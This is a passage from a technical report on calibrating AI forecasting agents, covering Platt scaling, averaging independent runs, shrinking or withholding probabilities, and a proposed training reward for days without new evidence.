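The researcher chooses the values of a and b that best fit past outcomes. A value of a below 1 pulls probabilities toward 50%, while b shifts them all up or down. Murphy also tried a version with a separate shift for each source of questions, because the model tended to be overconfident on Polymarket and underconfident on DBnomics, a database of economic and other statistics.

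In preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, ordinary Platt scaling raised the Brier Index (higher is better) by 0.72 points with access to market prices and by 1.48 without it. Separate shifts increased the gains to 0.98 and 1.80. For a forecaster with an index of 70, a gain of 1.48 would lower the Brier score from 0.090 to about 0.081. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Murphy found no statistically clear overall gain.

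A correction also depends on when the model made the forecasts used to fit it. Suppose an agent's first forecasts are slightly overconfident, with log-odds 1.25 times as large as they should be. Setting a = 0.8 corrects them exactly. The agent then updates ten times without new evidence, and each update multiplies its log-odds by 1.1, as in the earlier model of an overweighted prior. Together, the ten updates multiply the log-odds by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6.

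| For events with a true chance of 70% | First forecast | After ten empty updates |
|---|---|---|
| Reported probability | 74% | 94% |
| After the correction fitted to first forecasts | 70% | 90% |
| Value of a needed to restore 70% | 0.80 | 0.31 |

The later forecast is 24 points too high, and the old correction lowers it by only four points. The corrected forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.25, no better than always answering 50%. Using a = 0.31 for every forecast would make the first forecast too low, reducing it to 58%.

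Software that can count the updates an agent makes without new evidence could restore the forecast the agent held before the first of them. This would be simpler than fitting a separate correction for each number of such updates.

Platt scaling also needs care on FutureSim's open-ended questions, where the leading answer often has a probability below 50%. With b at zero, correcting for overconfidence by setting a = 0.8 moves probabilities toward 50%, which would raise GPT 5.5's 34% forecast for its leading answer to who would be Nepal's next prime minister to 37%.

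### Averaging several runs

Averaging independent runs needs no record of past outcomes. The improvement in the Brier score, compared with a typical single run, equals the variance of the forecasts:

average score of single runs − score of the average = average of (pₖ − p̄)²

where pₖ is the forecast from run k and p̄ is the average forecast. Murphy found that scores improved as the number of runs increased, and that averaging log-odds instead of probabilities gave a small further boost.

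Averaging runs helps more when the runs disagree more. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on market questions, the spread given earlier was 9.4 percentage points without the belief state, which implies that averaging would improve the Brier score by roughly 0.009. With the belief state, the spread was 3.0 points, which implies an improvement of about 0.001. Damani and colleagues also found only a modest improvement from averaging several confidence estimates for the same answer, because the estimates were usually similar.

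Averaging forecasts from several copies of an agent can help if the copies drift toward different answers, but it can't remove drift they all share. Suppose two answers are equally likely, and small random differences lead one copy to give them 90% and 10% and another to give them 10% and 90%. Each copy's expected FutureSim score is 0.18, while their average forecast of 50% for each answer scores 0.50. Averaging could have helped the three copies of DeepSeek V3.2 in FutureSim, whose forecasts moved apart when they ran alone.

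Disagreement between runs can also serve as a warning. Murphy tested a rule that pulled the combined forecast toward 50% when the runs disagreed, but the method for choosing the strength of the pull set it to zero, so the rule had no effect. The rule would also miss drift shared by all the runs, since they would still agree.

### Lower probabilities or none

Shrinking an agent's probabilities toward zero limits its losses under FutureSim's score. Halving every probability raises the worst possible score from −1 to −0.25, because the penalty for a wrong answer depends on the square of its probability. It also lowers the best possible score from 1 to 0.75.

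Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the agent is overconfident. The table shows expected scores when an agent names one answer to a question.

| The agent's answer | Keep the forecast | Halve the probability | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| States 60%, true chance 25% | −0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| States 90%, true chance 90% | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0 |

Halving gains 0.12 points on the first answer and loses 0.20 on the second. If all the agent's answers were like one of these two, halving would improve its average score only if more than about 63% were overconfident like the first. Abstaining on every question guarantees a score of zero but makes no use of what the agent knows.

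Chandak and colleagues suggest that an agent could instead replace an answer with "I do not know" when its stated probability is below 10%. This may be useful where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, but it would not protect against growing overconfidence. As the agent's stated probabilities drift upward, more of its answers pass the threshold, so it abstains less often while its probabilities become less reliable. Under FutureSim's score, the agent would also lose a small expected gain on every calibrated answer the rule removed.

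When no new evidence has arrived, the agent can instead keep its last forecast. In the frozen-news run, GPT 5.5 would have scored at least as well by keeping its first forecasts as by abstaining on every question.

### Training on days without news

Chai et al., Damani et al., Chandak et al. and Murphy report no training or tests designed around days without news. Chai et al. come closest because their rubric allows full marks for an unchanged forecast, but their agents could search the live web throughout training.

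Xu and colleagues call for future research on calibration under distribution shift, when conditions differ from those in training. A model that has only learned to make first forecasts or to respond to fresh search results would face such a shift during a long stretch without news.

Researchers could create suitable training examples with a replay like the one Goel and colleagues built, using the condition proposed earlier in which the date stays fixed and the agent can open only articles it has already read. The reward could be

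−(new probability − old probability)²

summed over all the outcomes. This reward would be available immediately, because the right forecast in these examples is normally the old one.

An agent trained only on such examples could learn never to revise. The training would also need days with important news, with the agent's forecasts scored against the outcomes, and some stored forecasts with clear mistakes that the agent should correct without waiting for news.
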